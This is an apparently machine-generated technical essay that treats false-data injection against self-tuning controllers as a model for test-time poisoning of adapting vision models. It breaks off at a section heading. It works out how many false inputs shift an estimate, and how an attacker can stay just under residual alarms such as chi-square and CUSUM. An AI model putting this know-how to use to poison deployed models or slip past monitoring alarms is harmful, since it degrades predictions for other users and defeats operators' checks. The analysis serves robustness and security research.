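# False data against self-tuning controllers as a model for poisoning test-time adaptation in vision systems

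## Self-tuning controllers, test-time adaptation and false data

A self-tuning controller estimates the unknown parameters of the system it controls while running, and recomputes its control law from the estimates. Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a similar practice in computer vision, in which a trained model keeps updating itself during use from the unlabelled images it is given to classify. In both cases the incoming data change the parameters, so anyone who supplies some of the data can change the parameters too. The question is how many hostile inputs it takes to shift them.

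Control engineers have studied self-tuning without falsified data since the 1950s, when designers of autopilots for fast aircraft needed settings that could change with flight conditions. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early solution, the "MIT rule", which moves a controller's parameters down the gradient of its squared error. By the early 1960s Bernard Widrow and others were using the same kind of update for pattern recognition, and Widrow's filters became one of the foundations of neural networks. This shared history makes the comparison between controllers and vision models worth trying, but it doesn't make it correct. One large difference is that a controller's last prediction can soon be checked against a measurement, whereas an adapting vision model never gets such a check.

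### The self-tuning controller

The classic design comes from Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, who joined a least-squares estimator to a minimum-variance regulator, meaning a control law that keeps the output as steady as the noise allows. The result runs in a loop:

1. Estimate: fit a model of the machine to the measurements so far.
2. Recompute: derive the control law from that model, as if the estimates were the true values.
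3. Act: apply the control, measure the output, and go back to the estimate.

Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, call this scheme indirect adaptive control, because the data change the controller only by changing the model of the machine. Recomputing the controller as if the estimates were correct is called certainty equivalence. It makes no allowance for uncertainty in the estimates, so anything that shifts an estimate can shift the control action at the next step.

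Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The output y and the control input u obey

y(t+1) = −a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

and the controller doesn't know a. It takes b to be 1, finds the value â that best fits the past data, and sets u(t) = â·y(t), which cancels the part of the next output that the model can predict. In Åström's simulation the true a was −0.5, and after 50 steps the performance was very close to the best that anyone could get with a known. The odd part is that the estimate itself was wrong. The noise in the simulation was correlated from one step to the next, which biases least squares, and the controller ended up at the optimal law anyway. Åström and Wittenmark proved a general version: if the estimates converge, the control law is the one an engineer would have computed from the true parameters.

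So a self-tuning controller can control well with wrong estimates, which makes good control poor evidence that the estimates are right. *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain* (Liu, 2026) gives convergence rates for the case where the controller only has to hold the output at zero. After n steps, the squared error in the coefficient ratios that matter for control shrinks about as fast as log log n / n, while the squared error in the full set of parameters shrinks only like log log log n / log n, which is extremely slow. "Moving" such a system can therefore mean changing its estimates or changing its behaviour, and there is no reason to expect both to take the same number of false inputs.

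For a machine with more parameters, the model is

y(t) = φ(t)'θ + noise

Here y(t) is the measurement at time t, and θ is the vector of unknown parameters. The regressor φ(t) is the vector of known signals that multiplies them, in Liu's case the last few outputs and the last few control inputs. The prime turns the column φ into a row, so that φ'θ is a single number. Recursive least squares updates the estimate θ̂ each time a measurement arrives:

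e(t) = y(t) − φ(t)'θ̂(t−1)

K(t) = P(t−1)φ(t) / (λ + φ(t)'P(t−1)φ(t))

θ̂(t) = θ̂(t−1) + K(t)·e(t)

P(t) = (P(t−1) − K(t)φ(t)'P(t−1)) / λ

The residual e(t) is the difference between the measurement and the current model's prediction. The gain K(t) sets how far the residual moves each parameter. The matrix P is large in directions about which past data give little information, so the estimator makes bigger corrections there than in directions where it already has plenty of data. Persistent excitation is the condition that the regressors keep supplying information about every direction. The estimator discounts older data at each step by the forgetting factor λ, which is at or just below 1. With λ = 1, the case Liu analyses, it weights all data equally. With λ = 0.99, a reading 100 steps old has about 37% of the weight of a new one.

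With a single parameter and φ always equal to 1, the estimator just tracks an average. With no forgetting, the thousandth reading gets a gain of about one thousandth, and the estimate becomes harder to move the longer the system runs. With λ = 0.99, the gain settles at 1 − λ, or one hundredth, and stays there. A single reading that is off by 10 units then moves the estimate by 0.1, however long the system has run. Engineers choose λ below 1 so that the controller can follow a machine that wears or a load that changes, but this also leaves it open to false readings. Åström lists the forgetting rate among the settings that a person must fix in advance, along with the number of parameters, their starting values and the sampling rate.

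Liu identifies another weakness, which arises when the effect of the input on the output is unknown. The control law then divides by an estimate of that effect, so an estimate close to zero produces a very large control action. A modest shift in this estimate can therefore matter far more than the same shift in another parameter.

In 1975, Åström's simplest self-tuning controller took at most 30 lines of FORTRAN, and a self-tuning autopilot had already steered a supertanker for more than a year.

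### Four ways to adapt a vision model

Vision models lose accuracy when the images they process in use differ from those in training, such as when there is fog or the lens is dirty. The usual tests are CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the test images of three standard datasets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, designed this kind of test around common corruptions rather than the worst-case changes an adversary would pick.

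Three of the four methods work on batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each internal feature x of the network:

output = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The mean μ and variance σ² describe how the feature is distributed, γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All of these normally stay frozen after training. In fog, the features have different means and variances, so the later layers receive numbers outside the range they were trained on.

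**Recomputing batch statistics.** The simplest repair is to measure μ and σ² afresh on the images being processed together. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the fresh values with the training values:

μ = N/(N+n)·μ(training) + n/(N+n)·μ(batch)

and likewise for σ². Here n is the number of images in the batch and N is a setting that makes the training data count as if they were N images. On ImageNet-C this raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of only eight images, and to 50.7% with complete statistics. The gain isn't universal. For the largest network they tested, which had pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, recomputing the statistics made the corruption error slightly worse (47.3 against 45.7, on a scale relative to an older network).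 Operators of very large pre-trained models may have less reason to accept the risk in the first place.

**Running averages (DUA).** Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, wanted a method that works on one image at a time, as in a car driving into fog. Their Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA) turns each arriving image into a batch of 64 by flipping, cropping and rotating it, computes the mean and variance of that batch, and moves the stored values a little towards them:

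μ(k) = (1 − w(k))·μ(k−1) + w(k)·μ(image k)

The weight w(k) is 0.1·0.94ᵏ + 0.005, which falls from about 0.1 to about 0.005 by the hundredth image. The resulting update is nearly the one-parameter estimator described above. If w were fixed, it would be exactly the update that recursive least squares converges to with φ = 1 and a forgetting factor λ = 1 − w, so DUA's floor of 0.005 corresponds to λ = 0.995.

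DUA adapts quickly. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, average error fell from 49.2% to 36.4% after five images and to 28.3% after 25, and barely improved after that. If five genuine images can lower error this much, a handful of manipulated ones could probably raise it, although genuine images with the same corruption, such as fog, all shift the model in the same direction. The changes can also reverse. When Mirza and colleagues switched a detector of cars and pedestrians from clear weather to fog and back, it quickly recovered its clear-weather performance.

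**Entropy minimisation (Tent).** *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) recomputes μ and σ² on every batch and also trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. It has no labels to train on, so it uses the model's confidence as the signal. It measures confidence by the entropy H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability that the model assigns to class c. H is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. After each batch, Tent moves γ and β a small step down the gradient of H. The model has already made its predictions for that batch, so the step affects only the next batch.

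Tent lowers the entropy of a model's predictions because confident predictions are, on average, more often correct. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent, so most of the benefit came from the statistics rather than the gradient step. But for a single image, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to give all the probability to whichever class is already ahead, which raises confidence without making the prediction more accurate. Wang and colleagues guard against this by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch. When such a guard fails, the model can collapse and assign nearly all inputs to one or a few classes. Tent can also do damage with no attacker present. When Wang and colleagues adapted a model of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

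**Test-time training (TTT)**, described in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), starts earlier, by changing how the model is built. The network has a shared feature extractor with two branches on top. One branch classifies the image, and the other predicts whether the program has rotated it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In use, the program rotates each new image itself, so it knows the right answer, and trains the feature extractor on this rotation task before classifying the image. This helps to the extent that the two tasks' gradients for the shared parameters point in similar directions. The standard version takes ten gradient steps per image and then discards the changes, while the online version takes one step per image and keeps it.

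For an attacker, these methods differ mainly in how long their changes last. Recomputed statistics last for one batch, so a hostile image can affect only the images processed with it. DUA's averages, Tent's γ and β, and the online version of TTT all carry changes forward, so a hostile image can affect predictions for later users. Standard TTT processes each image separately and keeps nothing afterwards, so a hostile image cannot affect anyone else's predictions.

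Most of the poisoning experiments on vision models use the four methods above or closely related ones, but the field includes many others. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats test-time adaptation as a special case of test-time learning, which also covers systems that update prompts, small add-on modules or all their parameters, and some that learn from tools or users.

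### False data, stealth and what the attacker knows

False-data injection means replacing or altering the measurements that a controller or estimator receives. If an attacker adds an amount d to one measurement, the residual grows by d and the estimate immediately moves by an extra K(t)·d. Past outputs are part of the regressor φ, so the false value stays there for the next few steps and distorts those updates as well. The controller also uses the shifted estimate to act on the machine, which changes the true measurements that follow.

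The corresponding attack on a vision model is to submit a poisoned input, meaning one intended to change how the model treats other inputs. This differs from the better-known adversarial example, where the attacker wants a wrong answer for their own image. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes how malicious images in a test batch can disrupt predictions on other users' unaltered images. The attack may be untargeted, meant to reduce accuracy in general, or targeted, meant to produce a particular wrong answer.

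A stealthy attack keeps the monitored signals within the range the alarm treats as normal. In a controller, the natural signal to monitor is the residual. The operator of an adapting vision model has no true labels and so can't monitor accuracy. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) therefore defines an attack as stealthy if the statistics of the model's predictions stay close to what they would be without the attack. An attack that makes the model classify every "stop" sign as "go" may fail this test because "go" becomes suspiciously common.

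Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the current parameters, while a grey-box attacker has only partial knowledge, typically of the original published model. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that white-box results exaggerate the danger, because the parameters change with every batch on a server that the attacker can't read. In their threat model, the attacker also can't see other users' images or send all the poison before adaptation begins, and every query counts towards the attacker's budget, even if it looks harmless. These assumptions seem right for a shared online service, but less obviously so where an insider or a thief can copy the running model.

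Su and colleagues classify the attack in Cong, He and colleagues (2023), *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, as grey-box, but that attacker doesn't have the model's parameters, architecture or outputs. The attacker knows which adaptation method is in use and roughly what the training data looked like, which is enough to train a stand-in model and craft images on it. Counts of poisoned inputs aren't directly comparable between attackers with such different knowledge, and ten images in total is a different measure from 10% of every batch.

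### Where the parts match

| Part | Self-tuning controller | Adapting vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Output y of the machine | **Missing**: an image arrives, but no measured answer to check the prediction against |
| Regressor | Past outputs and control inputs, φ | The image and the internal features computed from it |
| Gain | K, computed from past regressors | Blending weight of the statistics, or learning rate |
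| Residual | y − φ'θ̂ | Substitutes: shift in feature means, entropy of the predictions, error on the rotation task |
| Alarm | Test on the size of the residual | Test on the statistics of the predictions |

The match is closest for running averages, where the feature mean of each new image serves as a measurement of the image's appearance, though not of its class. It is loosest for Tent, whose training signal comes entirely from the model's own output, so a confident mistake produces almost no correction. TTT falls between them because it learns from correct labels, but for a different task.

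The attackers also differ in their control over the input. Someone who tampers with a sensor changes readings that would have arrived anyway, and may control all of them. In an attack on a shared vision service, the attacker adds images to a stream that other people also feed, and each legitimate image may undo some of the attacker's effect on the parameters.

Four kinds of evidence help establish how many hostile inputs an attack needs. Proofs about controllers and alarms give limits that hold for any attacker, but only under assumptions such as a linear machine and noise of a known type. Simulations drop some of those assumptions and test particular attacks on particular controllers. Benchmark experiments on vision models count poisoned images and measure the lost accuracy directly, usually with CIFAR or ImageNet pictures in a stream the experimenters arranged. Records of adaptive systems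 in use are the only evidence of what operators deploy and what has gone wrong.

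## Proofs about adaptive controllers: excitation, drift and the number of false readings

Least squares makes its largest corrections where past data give the least information, so a false reading does the most damage there. Control theorists have made this idea precise, and for simple machines they have derived counts of false readings.

### Persistent excitation

Brüggemann and Bitmead (2020), in *Exponential convergence of recursive least squares with forgetting factor for multiple-output systems*, define persistent excitation by a matrix inequality. For a single measured output it requires a window length S and two positive numbers α and β such that, for every starting time j,

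αI ≤ φ(j)φ(j)' + φ(j+1)φ(j+1)' + … + φ(j+S)φ(j+S)' ≤ βI

I is the identity matrix, and the matrix inequalities mean that for any vector v of length 1, the sum of (φ(i)'v)² over the window lies between α and β. The upper bound only rules out regressors that grow without limit. The lower bound is more useful because it guarantees that every window provides information about every direction in parameter space. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that a single regressor gives information about only one direction at any instant, which is why the condition has to cover a stretch of time.

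With two parameters, if φ is always (1, 1), the measurements determine only the sum θ₁ + θ₂, not the individual values, so the condition fails. If φ alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum of φφᵀ over any two consecutive steps is the identity matrix, and the condition holds with α = 1. If φ alternates between (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the same sum is 2 in the first direction but only 0.02 in the second. The condition still holds, but barely, and most of the problems in this section come from cases like this one.

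Under persistent excitation, and with no noise, recursive least squares with forgetting converges exponentially to the true parameters. The proof uses the information matrix R(t), which is the inverse of P(t) and follows a simple rule:

R(t) = λR(t−1) + φ(t)φ(t)'

Each step discounts the old information by λ and adds what the new regressor supplies. Brüggemann and Bitmead show that the quantity W = θ̃'Rθ̃, where θ̃ is the error in the estimate, shrinks by at least the factor λ at every step, whatever the regressors are. This alone doesn't guarantee that θ̃ shrinks, because R may shrink just as fast. Persistent excitation keeps R above a fixed positive bound, so as W shrinks, the squared error stays below a constant times λᵗ. With λ = 0.99, that bound halves every 69 steps.

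If the measurement noise is bounded, the error in the estimate ends up no larger than a constant times that bound. The same guarantee covers false readings of bounded size, so an attacker who must keep each false reading small can do only limited damage to a well-excited estimator. But the constant depends on the excitation and can be very large.

### How far false readings shift an estimate

The update equations for recursive least squares can be rewritten in terms of R:

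R(t)θ̂(t) = λR(t−1)θ̂(t−1) + φ(t)y(t)

Suppose the attacker adds an amount d(t) to the measurement at time t, so that y(t) = φ(t)'θ + d(t), leaving out genuine noise. Subtracting R(t)θ from both sides and applying the result repeatedly from time 0 gives

θ̂(t) − θ = P(t)·[λᵗR(0)(θ̂(0) − θ) + Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏφ(k)d(k)]

with the sum running from k = 1 to t. The first term is what remains of the error in the starting guess. The second is the shift that the false readings cause:

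shift = P(t) · Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏφ(k)d(k)

Doubling the error in every false reading doubles the shift. The multiplier P(t) depends only on the regressors, not on the measured values.

This formula treats the regressors as fixed, but often they aren't, because φ usually includes past outputs. If a false reading also changes the regressor by δ(k), the formula still works with the falsified regressor in place of φ(k) and d(k) − δ(k)'θ in place of d(k). It doesn't cover feedback through the machine, which needs a separate calculation, given below.

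The first case has one parameter, with λ = 0.99 and false amounts no larger than 0.1. If φ = 1 at every step, the shift is at most a weighted average of the false amounts, so it never exceeds 0.1, even if the attacker falsifies every reading for a year.

Now let φ = 0.05 at every step. The information settles at 0.05²/(1 − 0.99) = 0.25, so P = 4. If the attacker adds 0.1 to each of n readings, the shift is

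4 × 0.05 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 = 2(1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The parameter error passes 1 at the 69th false reading and approaches 2. This happens because the regressor is so weak that an error of 2 in the parameter changes the predicted output by only 0.1, so a reading falsified by 0.1 looks the same as a parameter that is off by 2.

The number of false readings needed also depends on the estimator's history. If φ had been 1 for a long time and dropped to 0.05 just as the attack began, the stored information would start at 100 instead of 0.25. The attacker would then need 597 false readings to move the estimate by 1.

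### Wind-up after a quiet period

When the regressor is exactly zero, a false reading has no effect on the estimate, because the gain is zero too. The estimator goes on forgetting, though. With λ = 0.99 and φ = 1, R settles at 100 and the gain at 0.01. After 500 steps with φ = 0, R has fallen to 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66, and P has grown about 150-fold. If φ then returns to 1 and the first reading is false, the gain on it is

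1/(0.99 × 0.657 + 1) ≈ 0.61

So a single false reading moves the estimate by 61% of the reading's error, compared with 1% under steady excitation. After 1,000 quiet steps, the figure is over 99%. Engineers call this growing sensitivity estimator wind-up. In a controller with many parameters, it happens separately in each direction that the regressors do not excite, so the estimate can be very easy to move in one direction even when it is hard to move in most others.

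The damage fades if genuine readings follow. Ten genuine readings with φ = 1 reduce the remaining effect from 61% to about 8% of the falsehood, but the controller acts on the bad estimate in the meantime.

Wind-up comes from forgetting. Without it (λ = 1), P can't grow, and under persistent excitation P shrinks to zero, as *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) shows.

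### Drift inside the control loop

The third case lets the false readings feed back through the machine. To keep the algebra short, the controller here has no estimator and adjusts its feedback gain k directly, raising it for as long as the measured output differs from zero:

- machine: dx/dt = ax + u
- sensor: y = x + b
- control: u = −ky
- adaptation: dk/dt = γy²

The constant b is the false part of the reading, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If b = 0, the output dies away and k settles at a finite value. With b present, the measured output obeys

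dy/dt = −(k − a)y − ab

so it can't come to rest at zero. Once k exceeds a, the output follows the slowly moving value y ≈ −ab/(k − a). Putting this into the adaptation rule gives dk/dt ≈ γa²b²/(k − a)², and integrating gives

(k − a)³ ≈ 3γa²b²t

The gain grows without bound, as the cube root of time. The machine is settling at x = −b, but the control seems to be getting better because the measured output |y| = ab/(k − a) keeps shrinking.

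In these equations a high gain does no harm. Real actuators respond with a delay, however, and a high gain combined with a delay causes oscillation. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and γ = 10, and add two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each. The loop's characteristic polynomial is then

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1)

which is stable only while 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(k − 1), or k < 16.2. The gain reaches that limit when t ≈ 15.2³/7.5, about 470 seconds. At that moment |y| is about 0.033, one fifteenth of the falsehood that caused the drift. After that the oscillations grow, y² grows with them, and the gain climbs faster still. At ten readings a second, the attack would have taken roughly 4,700 false readings, all with the same modest error.

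This slow movement of the adapted values, under a small error that the data don't correct, is called parameter drift. Halving γ doubles the time to instability. Halving b quadruples it, to about 1,870 seconds, but any b above zero eventually causes instability.

### Rohrs's counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that adaptive controllers were stable if the designer knew the structure of the machine's dynamics and nothing disturbed the output. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued that no physical machine meets either condition and that the controllers would eventually fail. Their first simulations contained errors, which they corrected in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983).

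The controller in the 1983 report adjusts two gains, one on the measured output and one on the command, so that the machine imitates a simple reference model. Its design assumes a first-order machine. The simulated machine was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where the second factor is a fast, heavily damped response that the design leaves out. The disturbance entered at the measured output, which makes it mathematically the same as a falsified sensor reading.

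| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability through a growing oscillation |
| Constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seemed to settle; feedback gain drifted until the loop became unstable |
| Zero | Constant 3.0 | Output settled for a long time with an error; gain grew until the loop became unstable |
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Instability |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |

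The rows show two different mechanisms. At 16.1 radians per second the loop delays a signal by exactly half a cycle, so the correction arrives with the wrong sign and reinforces the oscillation. The second and third rows show drift of the kind calculated above. The feedback gain started at 0.65, and this machine's loop becomes unstable at about 17, so the gain could drift a long way while the output looked settled. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, which agrees with the factor b² in the worked case.

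The amplitude of 0.5 was a quarter of the command, and the constant disturbance had to be as large as 3.0 to cause failure in a comparable time. Rohrs and colleagues argued that a smaller disturbance would also cause failure, only more slowly, if it persisted. In one run with a more lightly damped machine, an amplitude of 0.1 caused instability in about the same time as 0.5 had before. They reported similar results for discrete-time controllers, including the self-tuning regulator of Åström and Wittenmark.

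They concluded that engineers couldn't use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. Their counterexamples still hold for the unmodified algorithms, but the conclusion was too sweeping as a forecast, because designers later added safeguards such as leakage, dead zones and projection, which restrict when or how far a controller adapts.

### Bursting

Drift doesn't always end in permanent failure. Brian Anderson's paper *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that, with several widely used identification algorithms, the system's signals can suddenly become large and then subside when excitation is poor. They subside because the large oscillations give the estimator the information it needs to correct the drifted parameters. Once the loop calms down, that excitation is gone and the drift can start again.

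Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, built a very small system that does this. The true machine is

y(t+1) = θ₀y(t) + a + u(t)

and the controller's model leaves out the constant a. The controller tries to hold the output at a set value y₀. At equilibrium it succeeds exactly, with y = y₀, but its estimate is θ₀ + a/y₀. The output is therefore perfect while the parameter is wrong by a/y₀, an error that grows as the set value shrinks.

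In Åström's example, θ₀ = 1.5, y₀ = 1 and a = 0.9, so the estimate settles at 2.4 and the equilibrium is just stable. According to his linearised equations, the equilibrium becomes unstable at about a = 0.95. Beyond that limit the system leaves equilibrium, and in his simulation of the unstable case it goes through repeated bursts. If the set value is 0.5 instead of 1, the limit falls to about a = 0.48. The excitation is the size of the output, and halving it roughly halves the error at which the loop becomes unstable.

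Constant sensor errors produce the same pattern in modern estimators. Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger (2023), in *MHE under parametric uncertainty*, simulated a machine with state x, one sensor that reads x − 0.1 and another that reads θx + 0.1, where the true θ is 1. The estimator worked out x and θ together from the last 20 readings and its own earlier estimates. The machine's only input was a single pulse every 10,000 steps. Between pulses x died away, leaving readings of about −0.1 and 0.1 that contain no information about θ, and the estimate of θ drifted further and further from 1. Each new pulse made x large again, so the wrong estimate of θ caused a burst of error. An adaptive observer, an older kind of estimator, also drifted when the sensors were biased and converged when they were not.

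This is the clearest model of an attack among the examples, because the errors are small, constant and confined to the sensors. Nobody needs to time them, since the bursts come when the machine's legitimate operator does something.

### Small falsehoods with large effects

These examples each concern one algorithm, but Tsakalis (1997) proved in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that a very wide class of adaptive algorithms has the same problem. He assumed little more than that the algorithm finds the right parameters when the data are noise-free and persistently exciting, and that its estimate moves at finite speed. For any such algorithm, any wrong parameter value θ₀ and any limit on the disturbance, however small, there are regressors and a disturbance within the limit that drive the estimate to θ₀.

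The proof is short. Let θ* be the true value. Choose persistently exciting regressors small enough that φ'(θ₀ − θ*) stays within the limit, and let the disturbance equal that amount. The measurement becomes

y = φ'θ* + φ'(θ₀ − θ*) = φ'θ₀

which is exactly what an undisturbed machine with parameters θ₀ would produce. An algorithm that finds the right answer from good data must therefore find θ₀. The residual goes to zero as it does so, and no cleverer processing of the same readings can tell the two machines apart.

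If the regressor then becomes large in the direction of the parameter error, the prediction error jumps. Tsakalis showed that the worst recurring error equals

(largest regressor) × (largest possible parameter error) + (limit on the disturbance)

where the designer fixes the largest possible parameter error in advance by restricting the estimates to some allowed set. As the disturbance limit goes to zero, this worst case doesn't. It approaches a value that depends only on the regressors and the allowed set.

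Tsakalis's simulation shows this in a control loop. The machine accumulates its input, and the correct feedback gain is −1. For 85 time units the command is small, and a disturbance of at most 0.5 at the actuator makes the machine behave as if it had a strong tendency to return to zero. The controller responds by moving its gain close to +4. Then the disturbance stops and the command grows. The gain of +4 now amplifies every deviation, and the output bursts before the estimates recover. The burst recurs each time the cycle is repeated. With a smaller disturbance, Tsakalis got the same qualitative behaviour by reducing the command and lengthening the small-command phase.

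He also proved that an attacker isn't necessary. If the machine's parameters change slowly while the regressors are zero, the estimator can't detect the change, and the error appears all at once when excitation returns.

The theorem describes a worst case in which someone chooses the regressors and the disturbance together. An attacker who can only falsify a sensor doesn't choose the operator's commands and has to wait for a quiet period. The theorem also does not establish how long the drift takes. It therefore rules out any general guarantee based on the false readings being small, but it doesn't show that a given plant is easy to attack.

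### Was poor excitation the real fault?

Anderson's remedy for bursting was to supply inputs with rich spectra, meaning commands that vary at many frequencies. This suggests another reading of the counterexamples, in which the adaptation was sound but the experiments gave it too little information. A constant command, as in two of Rohrs's runs, can't identify two gains, so anything else the controller learned came from the disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that in the 1980s one group of researchers responded to such failures by keeping the adaptation rules and relying on persistently exciting commands, while another group changed the rules.

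This is a strong objection. In all the cases above, a small false signal did large damage only when it was comparable to the genuine signal or had a long time to act unopposed. With strong excitation, the shift in the first worked case never exceeded 0.1.

Excitation has practical limits as a defence, though. A controller usually has to keep something steady, and steady signals carry little information. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good tracking doesn't require persistent excitation, so an operator whose plant is running well gets no warning that excitation is missing. Adding test signals to provide it makes the control worse, and Muntwiler and colleagues note that ensuring enough excitation is typically impossible for general nonlinear systems.

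Not every kind of excitation helps. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved that parameters can drift to instability even with persistently exciting signals and arbitrarily slow adaptation. Stability depends on which frequencies carry the signal's energy. The loop's response makes the parameter correction point the right way on average at some frequencies and the wrong way at others, and the adaptation is unstable if the latter dominate. Rohrs's fourth run, which had a strong command at 16.1 radians per second and no disturbance, fits this description.

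Liu, however, proved that a self-tuning regulator without forgetting stays stable and tracks optimally even when the command is zero, because the noise supplies enough information. The proof assumes that each noise value has a mean of zero given everything that came before. A sensor with a constant bias violates this assumption, and so does an attacker who keeps pushing the readings in one direction.

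More recent work accepts that some directions will lack excitation and tries to handle them separately. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, replace the identity matrix in the definition with a projection Φ onto the directions that do receive information:

k₁Φ ≤ ∫ φφ' dt ≤ k₂Φ

over every window of fixed length, with k₁ and k₂ positive. With regressors (sin t, −sin t), for instance, an estimator can learn the difference between two parameters but not their sum. The algorithm of Cao and colleagues works out from the data which directions are which. Without noise its error shrinks exponentially in the excited ones, and with noise it converges to the best least-squares fit. They also propose letting several estimators share what they know, so that each fills in the directions that another lacks.

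This removes some of the danger, since an estimator that can detect an uninformed direction needn't treat the first reading there as almost certain. It doesn't help in a weakly excited direction, where the estimate still depends on the relative sizes of the false data and the genuine signal, as in the case with φ = 0.05.

### How many false readings are enough

For one parameter under steady conditions, the offset formula turns directly into a count. To shift an estimate by an amount Δ with constant false amounts d, an attacker needs

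n = log(1 − φΔ/d) / log λ

readings, rounded up, and if φΔ is as large as d, no number is enough. For a shift of 1:

| Forgetting factor λ | Regressor φ | False amount d | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 | No number is enough |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No number is enough |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 7 |
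| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 693 |

With λ = 1, and φ = 0.05 and d = 0.1 as before, the attacker needs one false reading for every genuine reading taken before the attack, so the number needed grows with the system's age.

The number of false readings an attack needs should depend more on gain and excitation than on the size of each falsehood, because of how much each quantity can vary in practice. In the table, halving the excitation has exactly the same effect as doubling the falsehood, and in the drift calculation the size matters more than the adaptation speed, since it enters as b² and the speed only as γ. But the sensor's range and any alarm on the residual keep the falsehoods small, while excitation can fall to almost nothing whenever a machine runs quietly. In the second worked case, 500 quiet steps raised the gain on a single reading about sixtyfold. If two attacks both have to stay inconspicuous,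 most of the difference in their counts should therefore come from the state of the estimator.

An experiment could refute this. It would hold the size of each falsehood fixed, vary the adaptation rate and the amount of genuine information, and test whether the count changes much.

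## Proofs about detection: how much a false signal can do before an alarm

The counts in the previous section are based on the assumption that an alarm on the residual keeps each false signal small. The limit on its size depends on the type of alarm and on whether the model that produces the residuals is learning from the false data.

### Two kinds of residual alarm

A residual alarm tests whether the residuals are too large to be noise. The chi-square test checks each time step separately. With one sensor, it squares the residual and divides by the residual's variance in normal operation. With several sensors, it computes r'Σ⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix in normal operation. If the noise is Gaussian, the result follows a chi-square distribution, which the engineer can use to set the threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms.

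If one sensor's residuals have a variance of 1 and the detector is set to give a false alarm on 1% of readings, the threshold for the squared residual is 6.63, so the alarm sounds when the residual is beyond ±2.58. An attacker who knows the model's prediction can report a value 2.57 above it at every reading without ever setting off the alarm.

A cumulative test makes this harder by remembering earlier residuals. The usual version, CUSUM, keeps a running score S:

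S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ, and S then returns to zero. The allowance δ must be larger than the average size of a normal residual, or S would climb even without an attack. For Gaussian residuals with a variance of 1, that average is 0.80. With δ = 1, setting τ to about 2.6 gives one false alarm per 100 readings on average.

The attacker can now use up the threshold with a single residual of τ + δ = 3.6, but after that can't sustain a residual above δ = 1. Lowering δ towards 0.80 would lower this limit further, but would require a higher τ and so allow a larger initial jump. A test that keeps the signs of the residuals is better at detecting a constant false signal, because the signal adds up over time while genuine noise cancels out.

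| Test | Setting for false alarms on about 1% of readings | Largest constant residual without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square on one residual | r² above 6.63 | 2.58 |
| CUSUM on absolute residuals | δ = 1, τ ≈ 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Average of the last 100 signed residuals | Average beyond ±0.258 | 0.258 |

These limits apply to an attacker who replaces the whole reading, including its noise. An attacker who can only add a constant to genuine readings has less control. For example, adding 1 to every reading raises the chi-square test's alarm rate from 1% to 5.8%, which an operator would probably notice within a few hundred readings.

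### What memory buys in a real plant

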